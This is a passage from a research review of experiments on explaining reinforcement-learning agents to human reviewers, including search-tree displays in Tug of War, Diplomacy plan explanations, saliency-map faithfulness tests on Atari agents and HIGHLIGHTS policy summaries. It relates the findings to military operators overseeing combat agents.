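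The agent chooses its purchases by looking two rounds ahead. One neural network picks the 20 most promising purchases and the enemy's 10 most promising replies. Another predicts the battle that would follow each combination. The agent repeats this for a second round with fewer options, and a third network estimates the agent's chance of winning from each predicted battle. The agent then makes the purchase with the best result, assuming the enemy replies as well as it can.

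The reviewer sees part of this search as a tree. The explanation is intrinsic because the search selects the purchase. Unlike a list of Q-values, it includes a forecast of what the battlefield will look like next, which the reviewer can compare with the replay.

Dodge and colleagues tested how much the forecasts help. They gave some of 22 students the tree and the others only the list of possible purchases, with one value for each. Both groups watched the same agent make the same decisions. The students with the tree made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, nine of which reported a fault or something confusing. The other students made 20 such statements, four of which reported a fault or something confusing. In these reports, students with only the values disagreed with the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it had not spent all its money, while some students with the tree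 could point to a particular forecast and say that it was wrong.

The study was too small for a statistical comparison, but the difference in content is unsurprising. If a display shows only a value of 0.9 for a purchase, students can't prove it wrong from what happens in the next round. Most of the air combat agents in the earlier cases don't forecast the next state, so people reviewing their decisions would have the same problem as the students who saw only the values.

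People can also read plans into a tree that it doesn't contain. In an earlier study with 11 students, several felt certain that the agent had a long-term plan, such as destroying the enemy's lower base, although it was looking only two rounds ahead and the tree showed no such plan. An officer who made this mistake might expect the agent to continue an attack that it would drop in the next round.

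People did not explore the tree much. Recordings of 21 of the 22 students show that ten only moved around the display and zoomed in and out, although they could have opened further branches. About half of the users therefore saw only the explanation displayed at the start.

### Ten faults in a losing game

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports the main experiment. Its 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and had taken no classes in AI. They all watched a game of Tug of War that they knew the agent would lose, and looked for problems in two of the agent's decisions. Everyone saw the same explanations, but 33 people followed the review procedure and 32 searched in their own way.

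The two trees contained ten known faults, five in each. Half were errors in predicting the next state. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would have two Immortals, the most expensive troops, although the enemy had only one building that could produce them and each building makes one per round. The other half were errors in estimating the chance of winning. In one, the agent put its chance at over 99 per cent if it bought one Marine and 0.1 per cent if it bought two.

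| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

The procedure helped with each of the ten faults. The average share of faults found was about three times as high with it, which is a large effect. Khanna and colleagues say that the procedure made people almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which overstates the change in likelihood. For example, if 10 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another find a fault, the second group's odds are six times as high, but its chance is only four times as high.

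It is less clear which part of the procedure produced the gain. People who followed it had to say why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change. They could label the problems they found, and they had to finish one row of the tree before starting the next. They also spent longer on both decisions. Any of these differences might account for much of the gain. A checklist that only made people go through the tree row by row might have helped nearly as much.

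Even with the procedure, people missed more than three quarters of the faults. Participants in a pilot study had rarely noticed the subtler faults, so the researchers exaggerated those before the experiment. Reviewers would probably find fewer faults in the same time if none had been exaggerated. People often reported the same fault more than once, and each repeat counted against them, so the low share of correct reports is less worrying than it looks.

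Both decisions in the study contained faults, so the results can't show how often people would report a fault in a sound decision. The faults were also errors in the agent's forecasts, which don't always lead to a bad order. For example, if the agent underestimates the value of a purchase it would have rejected anyway, its order stays the same. Correcting the forecast and letting the agent choose again would show whether the error had changed the order.

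The researchers found the faults by noticing natural errors in the agent's forecasts, then writing scripts to search for similar cases that broke the rules of the game. Scripts find faults of that kind faster than reviewers, who get tired. People are more useful for finding the first example of a fault that nobody has thought to write a script for. The experiment did not test this separately, but the reviewers who scored best tended to label problems in terms of the game, arithmetic or the agent's predictions, which suggests that they were looking for general patterns.

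All 65 people had explanations, so the experiment measures the effect of adding the procedure. It does not test whether people with explanations do better than people who only watch the replay.

### Predicting the next order

An earlier experiment by the same university, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, did include a group without explanations. The 124 participants had no background in AI and watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw bars for six kinds of expected reward, another saw saliency maps of the objects that most affected those predictions, a third saw both, and a fourth saw only the game and the score.

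At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and only those who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. The reward bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. During training, it sometimes attacked its own side at random and learned to predict heavy penalties for doing so. It kept predicting them after the random attacks had stopped, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Eight of the 124 participants noticed this, all of them among the roughly half who had seen the bars.

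Describing an agent is easier than predicting what it will do. Before each decision, people predicted which object the agent would attack, and no group improved during the session. At three of the 14 decisions, people without explanations did best and those with both kinds of explanation did worst. One person without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. Someone with both kinds tried to consider the agent's own health, which objects were enemies and how healthy each one was, and chose the wrong target. At two other decisions, every group did no better than guessing because the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest.

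Participants saw the explanations after each prediction, so the experiment tested whether they could apply what they had learned to a new situation. An operator who has to anticipate a wingman's next move has much the same task, and the experiment gives little reason to think that reward bars or saliency maps would reliably help. The task is easier for an operator who sees an order and its explanation together.

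Scoring predictions as right or wrong may hide some understanding. In the first example, the Blue fighter accelerated but gave firing almost as high a value. Someone who predicted that it would fire nearly understood it, but would get the same score as someone who predicted that it would turn away. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that traditional scoring can produce misleading results, and in a study with 69 participants they used a measure called Loss in Value, which allows for degrees of error. This measure is probably better for a developer, but firing and accelerating are very different to a pilot flying alongside Blue, even when their values are close.

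### Finding the decision that lost the game

In these experiments the researchers chose which decisions people examined, but a real reviewer has a whole game to go through. *Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, presents a 2021 tool that shows the whole game first, then single decisions, then the search tree. Its timeline shows the health of the bases, the troops in each lane and the agent's estimates of its chance of winning.

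One example follows an invented user called Jane, who knows StarCraft II. Jane sees on the timeline that the agent's lower base begins to lose health at the 13th decision. Two decisions earlier, the enemy had bought nine Marines for the lower lane, but the agent had predicted it would buy one Immortal. The agent then spent its money on the upper lane. Jane concludes that this left the lower lane exposed and led to the defeat. She also finds that at the 13th decision the agent estimated its chance of winning at 98.7 per cent with one purchase and 0.5 per cent with another that differed by a single Marine.

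The two estimates are good evidence of a fault, because one of the cheapest troops in the game should hardly ever make that much difference. Jane's account of the defeat is only a hypothesis, because the agent might have lost whichever lane it chose. Only rerunning the game repeatedly from that decision could settle the question. Working backwards from a defeat also makes it easy to blame a reasonable decision that turned out badly, and to overlook bad decisions in games the agent won.

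The timeline is still a sensible way to choose where to look. But the user in the example is fictional, and what she would find was known in advance, so the example shows how the tool is meant to work without testing how well real reviewers would do with it.

### Being persuaded and catching a bad order

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers fight over the continent in the years before the First World War. All players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them at the same time. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) uses a version without negotiation, so players can signal friendship or hostility only through their moves.

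The software explains a plan by simulating the next turn many times, keeping the plan fixed and using assumed policies for the other powers. One display shows the orders that the other powers are most likely to give. Another shows how well each power can expect to do under the plan and charts which powers tend to gain or lose together. A third display combines the first two.

The researchers recruited 26 people who knew the rules and analysed the answers of 23. On each of three boards, people saw two sets of orders, one of which the software rated higher. They said how willing they were to choose each set, then saw an explanation and answered again.

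| Display | More willing to choose the higher-rated plan | Less willing to choose the lower-rated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Likely orders | 57% | 52% |
| Expected results and shared interests | 65% | 43% |
| Both | 65% | 57% |

Whichever display they saw, at least 43 per cent of people moved in the direction the explanation supported, and at most 17 per cent moved the other way. With both displays, 41 per cent also said they now understood better how their preferred plan would affect friends and enemies, though nobody tested whether they did.

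Orner and colleagues treat the shift as an improvement in strategy. They are right if the higher-rated plan was better, but that rating came from the same simulations and value estimates as the explanation. The study had no board on which the software was wrong, so we can't tell from its results whether the explanation helped people judge the plans or they simply obeyed it.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose operators review two kinds of order, good ones and bad ones that the agent mistakenly rates highly:

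| | Accept a good order | Accept a bad order |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 90% | 70% |
| Explanation that exposes faults | 90% | 20% |

The persuasive explanation does harm by causing over-reliance: operators now accept 70 per cent of bad orders instead of 50. In a study that included only good orders, both explanations would appear equally helpful. Researchers can measure over-reliance only by showing people some explanations that support the wrong order.

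Orner and colleagues already had such an explanation from their other game, in which three robbery suspects played by GPT-4 tried to talk their way out of prison. The software's forecast of what the suspects would probably do next once included an outcome that never occurred when they played normally. The researchers sensibly left that display out of their user study of the game, but it would have been the most valuable item in a study about catching errors.

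In one test, GPT-4 also took the place of the human participants. It chose the higher-rated of two messages 47 per cent of the time without explanations and 91 per cent of the time with them. People and language models both seem to follow numerical ratings of their options, which is reassuring only if the ratings are right.

### Two tools for military users

US Army engineers have built displays to help mission planners and trainers understand an agent that learned to play a maritime wargame. The displays include charts of training results, heat maps of the agent's paths, pictures of its network weights, and graphs of what happens when parts of the system are removed. A heat map could show a planner where the agent usually goes, but not why it went there in a particular game. The network weights would mean little to anyone but a specialist. The engineers asked future users what they needed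 and built the prototypes to get their reactions. That is a good way to design a display, but users' reactions don't show whether it would help a planner catch a bad recommendation.

Kitware developed a more ambitious tool, *MIXTAPE*, with Penn State University, using Army funding. It trains teams of agents in StarCraft II and other simulations, then lets users replay two games side by side. Reward charts show, for example, when an agent puts reaching an objective ahead of fighting. Other displays summarise a policy as a small set of states with transitions between them, or group agents whose networks are active in similar ways.

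Kitware presents these groups as evidence of coordination. They may be, but units facing the same enemy can act alike without responding to one another, as with focused fire in StarCraft. The company is also experimenting with a language model that describes the agents' behaviour from video of the game, and may use language models to write after-action reviews automatically. Such a model could describe what happened quite well, but any reasons it gave for the agents' actions would be guesses.

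The plan for *MIXTAPE* includes controlled user studies of performance, usability and whether people trust the agents to the right degree. Kitware's account includes no results from these studies. Kitware, the developer, says the state summaries proved especially valuable for understanding failures, but this is its own judgement.

### From the review room to the control station

The experiments above show that people who know a game can find some of an agent's faults afterwards if they have the agent's forecasts, a set procedure and plenty of time. Finding faults is therefore the best-supported check, at least for agents that forecast the next state. However, none of the experiments recruited people for their military experience.

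For comparing an order with doctrine or the rules of engagement, the nearest evidence is still the small experiment by Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, in which people with explanations were better at noticing that a rule-based pilot had done the right thing for the wrong reason. The Tug of War tree shows win probabilities and troop counts but does not show whether an action is permitted. An operator can see that an order breaks a rule without knowing the agent's reasons. If the rules forbid firing on an unidentified aircraft, the order and the aircraft's identification are enough to detect a violation, and software can compare them before the missile is launched. The reasons matter when the order is legal and the operator wants to know whether the agent would have held fire if the aircraft had been unidentified.

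The evidence is thinnest on deciding when to override the agent. In the sixth step of the review, reviewers answer the right question, which is whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them. Dodge and colleagues asked this in their first study but cut it from their second, and Khanna and colleagues scored people on the faults they found. Nobody compared reviewers' willingness to rely on the agent with how good its decisions were. An experiment on overriding would have to mix sound and unsound orders, and count both the unsound orders people let through and the sound ones they stopped.

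Such an experiment would also need to time the reviews. Khanna and colleagues gave people between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision, after a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes. A full game of Tug of War has 40 decisions and lasts 20 minutes, so reviewing every decision at 10 minutes each would take more than six and a half hours. Dodge and colleagues leave open whether their procedure could work in real time.

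More explanation can make the time problem worse. In the experiment with reward bars and saliency maps, people had eight minutes for most decisions. The group with both displays could describe the agent best, but ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Anderson (2020), in a longer account of the experiment, reports that people who saw reward bars found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps.

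An operator with only a few seconds can't search a tree, but could respond to a warning based on earlier reviews. If reviewers had found that the agent's estimates sometimes jump from near-certain victory to near-certain defeat over a single Marine, software could detect such jumps and flag the order, giving the operator a specific reason to doubt it. Whether this would improve decisions depends on how often the warnings are false, because people tend to ignore warnings after too many false alarms.

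## Tests of saliency maps and policy summaries

A reviewer can follow a careful procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion if the explanation misdescribes the agent. Researchers ran the most controlled tests of whether explanations are accurate in simple video games, mainly Atari titles such as Breakout and Pac-Man. These games are convenient because a researcher can stop the game, move a single object and run the same agent again. The tests below date from 2018 to 2024.

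The methods carry over well to a combat simulator, which allows the same kind of experiment, but the results may not. The Atari agents mostly receive the screen as a picture, while the air combat agents in the earlier cases receive a list of numbers. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expects findings to hold for other kinds of input if they don't depend on how researchers altered the picture and the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. That would include a fighter with nine possible orders, but an agent that controls a rudder and throttle would need a modified method.

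### Altering the picture

A **saliency map** is a heat map over an agent's input that marks the parts with the most effect on its output. A common way to make one is to blur or cover a small patch of the screen, feed the altered picture to the network, and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this across the screen gives every patch a score. The simplest saliency methods, like Debrief but unlike Shapley values, alter one thing at a time, so they can miss two patches when either alone would be enough to produce the same output.

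People often read more into these maps than they contain. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were hardly testable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

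Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: what is bright on the map, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. A claim in this form predicts what should happen when the game changes. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it. Atrey and colleagues took a frame in which the tunnel was bright and shifted the bricks sideways, which should have made little difference to an agent that aims at tunnels. But the tunnel dimmed when it moved left and brightened when it moved right.

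This is evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong. The agent may have learned about tunnels on only one side of the screen, much as the fighter in the mirror-image test flew differently to the left and to the right. If so, a faithful map would also differ between the two sides.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the agent has to travel along every passage on the board while avoiding enemies. When Atrey and colleagues watched the agent's saliency maps, enemies near the player looked brighter than distant ones. The obvious interpretation is that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them. An instructor would probably interpret a similar map of a fighter's situation the same way.

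They first checked the impression against 1,000 frames of play by comparing how bright each of five enemies was with how far it was from the player, and found almost no relationship. One enemy tended to be slightly brighter when closer (a correlation of −0.275 between distance and brightness), and another slightly dimmer (0.119). Then they moved enemies closer to the player or farther away and made the maps again. Brightness hardly changed for any of the five, and even the weak tendencies disappeared.

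An enemy's brightness on the saliency map did not indicate how close the enemy was. The experiment measured the map and not the agent's next move, so the agent may still have responded to distance. Recording the agent's order each time an enemy moved would have tested this directly.

The score on the screen was also bright, often as bright as the player's own character. The agent may have associated a rising score with reward, or it may have used the score as a clock for replaying memorised moves, which could work because Amidar is deterministic. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed number in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They averaged 50 runs over the first 1,000 steps of play. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the brightness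 of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in normal play.

The map had correctly marked the score as important, since changing it harmed the agent. But it showed almost nothing about how much harm each change would do or how the agent used the score. Black's manager in the ground wargame Atlatl also receives the score, and could have memorised its orders in a similar way. An analyst could give the manager a false score and check whether it still chose the same objective.

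Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but poor at establishing them. They tested agents without memory in two games, and warn that repeated interventions would work less well on agents that remember earlier steps, as the commander in the Swiss air battles does. Kekić and colleagues' more recent method (2025) intervenes on the agent's actions, so it needs no heat map.

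### Scrambling the network

Another test is to replace the network's learned numbers with random ones and make the map again. If the map barely changes, it doesn't reflect what the network learned. Researchers introduced this test for image classifiers in 2018. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied it to five ways of making saliency maps, using 1,000 screens from each of four games. They randomized the network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, which produces the value of each action.

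Most of the methods passed. LIME, which divides the screen into patches, looked doubtful on one of three similarity measures, probably because its patch edges stayed in the same places. Noise Sensitivity had the more serious problem that its maps changed relatively little when the researchers scrambled the output layer, even though that layer affects the agent's choice most directly.

The cause was the formula. Noise Sensitivity blurs a patch and combines the changes in the outputs for all the actions:

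score = ½ × the sum of (change in output)² over all actions

Occlusion Sensitivity covers a patch and measures only how much the value of the chosen action falls. When Huber and colleagues used this formula in Noise Sensitivity, its maps depended much more on the output layer. Blacking out patches instead of blurring them made little difference.

Even the better formula can mislead an operator. Suppose that, for the Blue fighter in the first example, hiding its fuel level or Red's heading changes its Q-values as follows (the changes are invented).

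| Hidden input | Accelerate | Fire | Turn away | Noise Sensitivity | Occlusion Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 | 2.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Fuel level | 1.32 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Red's heading | 1.82 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

Hiding Blue's fuel level from it lowers the Q-value of every action, but Blue still accelerates. If Red's heading is hidden instead, Blue fires. Although only the heading affects Blue's choice, Noise Sensitivity gives fuel twelve times as much weight as the heading, and Occlusion Sensitivity gives it twice as much. A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is, and fuel changes only the value of the situation.

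In separate tests by Huber and colleagues, Occlusion Sensitivity was best at finding what affected the value of the situation, and SARFA, which looks for changes specific to the chosen action, was best at finding what affected the choice. An operator who wants to know why Blue accelerated instead of firing needs a map of what affected the choice, and the display should make clear which kind of map it shows.

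Passing the scrambling test is only a minimum, because a map can change with the network and still mark the wrong inputs. Huber and colleagues also hid the whole screen and uncovered about 1.2 per cent of it at a time, starting with the pixels that were brightest on the map. If the map is good, the output for the agent's original action should recover quickly. They did not use the reverse test, which hides the brightest pixels first, because it is too similar to the way these maps are made. Xiong and colleagues' 2025 check on their drone's Shapley values may have a similar weakness, because it removed inputs in simulation.

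The results depended heavily on what covered the hidden pixels. In Pac-Man, SARFA's maps scored 1.70 for the agent's choice of action when the cover was black, compared with 0.06 for random maps. When the cover was random noise, SARFA scored −0.74 and the random maps −0.22. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all five methods when the cover was noise. Using noise to make SARFA's maps raised its Pac-Man score with noise cover to 1.12, but its performance with black cover fell to about the level of random maps.

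Shapley values for a combat agent depend on the same kind of choice, because the analyst has to replace each hidden input with some value. For example, setting the distance to an enemy to zero would place the enemy at the fighter's own position. An analyst should try several replacements and distrust any Shapley value that changes greatly between them.

### Clips of decisive moments

A saliency map covers one moment, so somebody has to choose the moment. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, automate the choice. Their program watches an agent play many games and saves short clips of the situations in which its decision matters most. The clips together form a global explanation. The program calculates the importance of a situation as

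I(s) = the highest Q(s, a) − the lowest Q(s, a).

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions is the same one VIPER uses to weight its training examples. When a new situation is more important than the least important one in the summary, its clip replaces that one. In Amir and Amir's Pac-Man experiment, the summary contained five clips of 40 steps each, taken from 50 simulated games. A variant compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, to avoid showing five nearly identical escapes from a ghost.

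People who watched these clips were better at choosing the stronger of two agents than people who watched random clips or the start of the agent's play. The variant improved their choices further.

The following invented example shows how the formula is used to choose situations. In the first situation, Blue is in its usual position behind Red. In the second, Red has launched a missile at Blue.

| Situation | Accelerate | Fire | Turn away | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
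|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind Red | 2.32 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.32 | 0.32 |
| Missile approaching | −3.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If there is room for only one clip, *HIGHLIGHTS* picks Blue's position behind Red, where the two best orders are almost equally good. It leaves out the missile attack, where only one order gives Blue a reasonable chance. For Pac-Man, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* instead uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, because the game has several redundant actions that the agent often ignores. This version would pick the missile attack. Neither version would pick a position in which Blue will lose whatever it does, because all the values would be about equally low. An instructor might well want to see that position and the minute before it.

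More worryingly, the summary may leave out the blind spots that a validator is looking for, because the program relies on the agent's own estimates. If Blue has never learned to recognise a threat, it will give similar values to every order, and the program will treat the situation as unimportant. Adding clips from fights that the agent lost would be a simple way to catch some of these blind spots. The summary also doesn't show how often a manoeuvre occurs, since a manoeuvre used in every fight looks the same as one used in one fight in a hundred.

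*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers summaries useful for visual tasks but unsuitable for agents such as personal assistants. This shouldn't be much of an obstacle in combat simulation, because software can replay a battle on a map even if the agent received only numbers. A bigger obstacle is that the formula needs a separate value for each action, which actor–critic agents often don't provide. Amir and Amir also acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the number of actions. With 49 possible orders, as in Atlatl, one is more likely to be terrible and make an ordinary turn look decisive.

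A state can also be important because many of an agent's likely paths pass through it, even if a mistake there would do little harm. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) looks for such states and treats them as intermediate goals. In a grid with four rooms, its method picks out the doorways. For a ground force, the equivalent might be a bridge, which *HIGHLIGHTS* could miss if the force loses little by crossing a turn later.

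### Which part helped people

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether clips work better with saliency maps overlaid. They recruited 133 people online and showed them three Pac-Man agents. One had trained on the normal score, one had earned reward only for eating power pills, and one had received a large extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants saw either *HIGHLIGHTS* clips or random ones, with or without green highlighting from a saliency map. The researchers made the maps by tracing the network's output back through its layers rather than by covering parts of the screen.

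Participants described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf. Huber gives the average results:

| Clips | Score for picking objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| *HIGHLIGHTS* | 2.50 | 70% |
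| *HIGHLIGHTS*, with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips made the most difference. When choosing between agents, people who saw only random clips did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The saliency maps produced no significant improvement on either task. There were hints of a benefit in the choices of people who saw random clips and in the written descriptions of people who saw *HIGHLIGHTS* clips, but chance could explain both.

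Most people seem to have made little use of the maps. In the groups that had them, fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers about strategy mentioned the green highlighting. Huber suspects that the maps were hard to follow in a moving video. Some people in the pilot studies also misread them. They took widely spread highlighting as a sign that the agent was thorough, when it had not learned what was important. The maps may also have deserved less attention than Huber hoped, because they had not distinguished well between actions in scrambling tests.

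The next experiment replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports results from 127 people who judged agents in a driving game and 159 who judged Pac-Man agents. Participants had to identify which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. Reward bars significantly improved their answers in both games. *HIGHLIGHTS* clips helped only in Pac-Man, and combining them with reward bars was no better overall than showing the bars with randomly chosen situations.

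The researchers acknowledge that the task may have favored reward bars. In Pac-Man, it favored them more than the researchers acknowledge, because they had worked out each agent's true priorities partly from its Q-values, which the bars also display. The driving result is stronger evidence because the agents' priorities there followed from the training rewards. One agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Even so, people with bars saw still pictures and people without them saw videos, so the bars may not account for the whole difference.

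The Pac-Man display also showed bars only for the action the agent chose. As in the dogfight study, someone could therefore identify an agent's general priorities correctly and still give the wrong reason for a particular move.

In a third experiment, Huber combined *HIGHLIGHTS* with counterfactual pictures, which show how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. The 30 people who saw only the original screens identified the main object of interest for an average of 0.80 of three agents. The average was 1.18 for the 28 who also saw counterfactuals from an older method, and 1.65 for the 23 who saw counterfactuals from Huber's new one. The new method did significantly better than both alternatives.

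But neither kind of counterfactual helped people choose the right agent for a given goal. Huber points out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that a Pac-Man who survives longer will score more, but an aggressive one can score more by eating ghosts. Officers would know more about combat than these participants knew about Pac-Man, but they might make a similar mistake if the simulation's scoring rewarded something unexpected.

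People understood the agents better with the counterfactuals than with the original screens alone, but they were less satisfied with the explanations. Some complained about visual flaws in the generated pictures. Choosing a display by user satisfaction would therefore have meant rejecting the one that helped users most.

### Describing an agent by its differences

An officer who already knows the usual tactics might prefer to hear only the exceptions, such as "it follows doctrine, except that it withdraws earlier." Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this idea in a maze. Participants first memorised the policy of a player called Alice, who moves up if she is below the tenth row and down otherwise, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then used a decision tree to predict another player's next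 move. The complete tree gave a move at every leaf, while some leaves of the contrastive tree were labelled "same as Alice".

Both versions matched the player's policy in at least 99 per cent of the positions tested, so the experiment compared how easy they were to use rather than how faithful they were. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten. The results come from the 51 of 87 recruits who passed the practice questions.

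| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster predictions with |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference |
| Small | Large | Complete tree |
| Large | Small | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | Complete tree |

The contrastive version never significantly improved speed, accuracy or perceived difficulty, even when it was about half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this is because keeping Alice's policy in mind took extra effort. Forgetting the policy can't be the main reason, because 98 per cent of participants recalled it correctly halfway through.

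The balance could be different for a combat agent. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive descriptions to do better against complete ones when the complete ones get very large, as the trees for the simulated drones did. Officers have also spent years with their doctrine, while the participants had only just met Alice. But doctrine often leaves room for judgement, whereas Alice's rule gives one definite move in every position. Before relying on a description such as "same as doctrine", an instructor could give several officers the same positions and ask each what order they would expect. If their answers differ, they cannot tell from the description what the agent will do.
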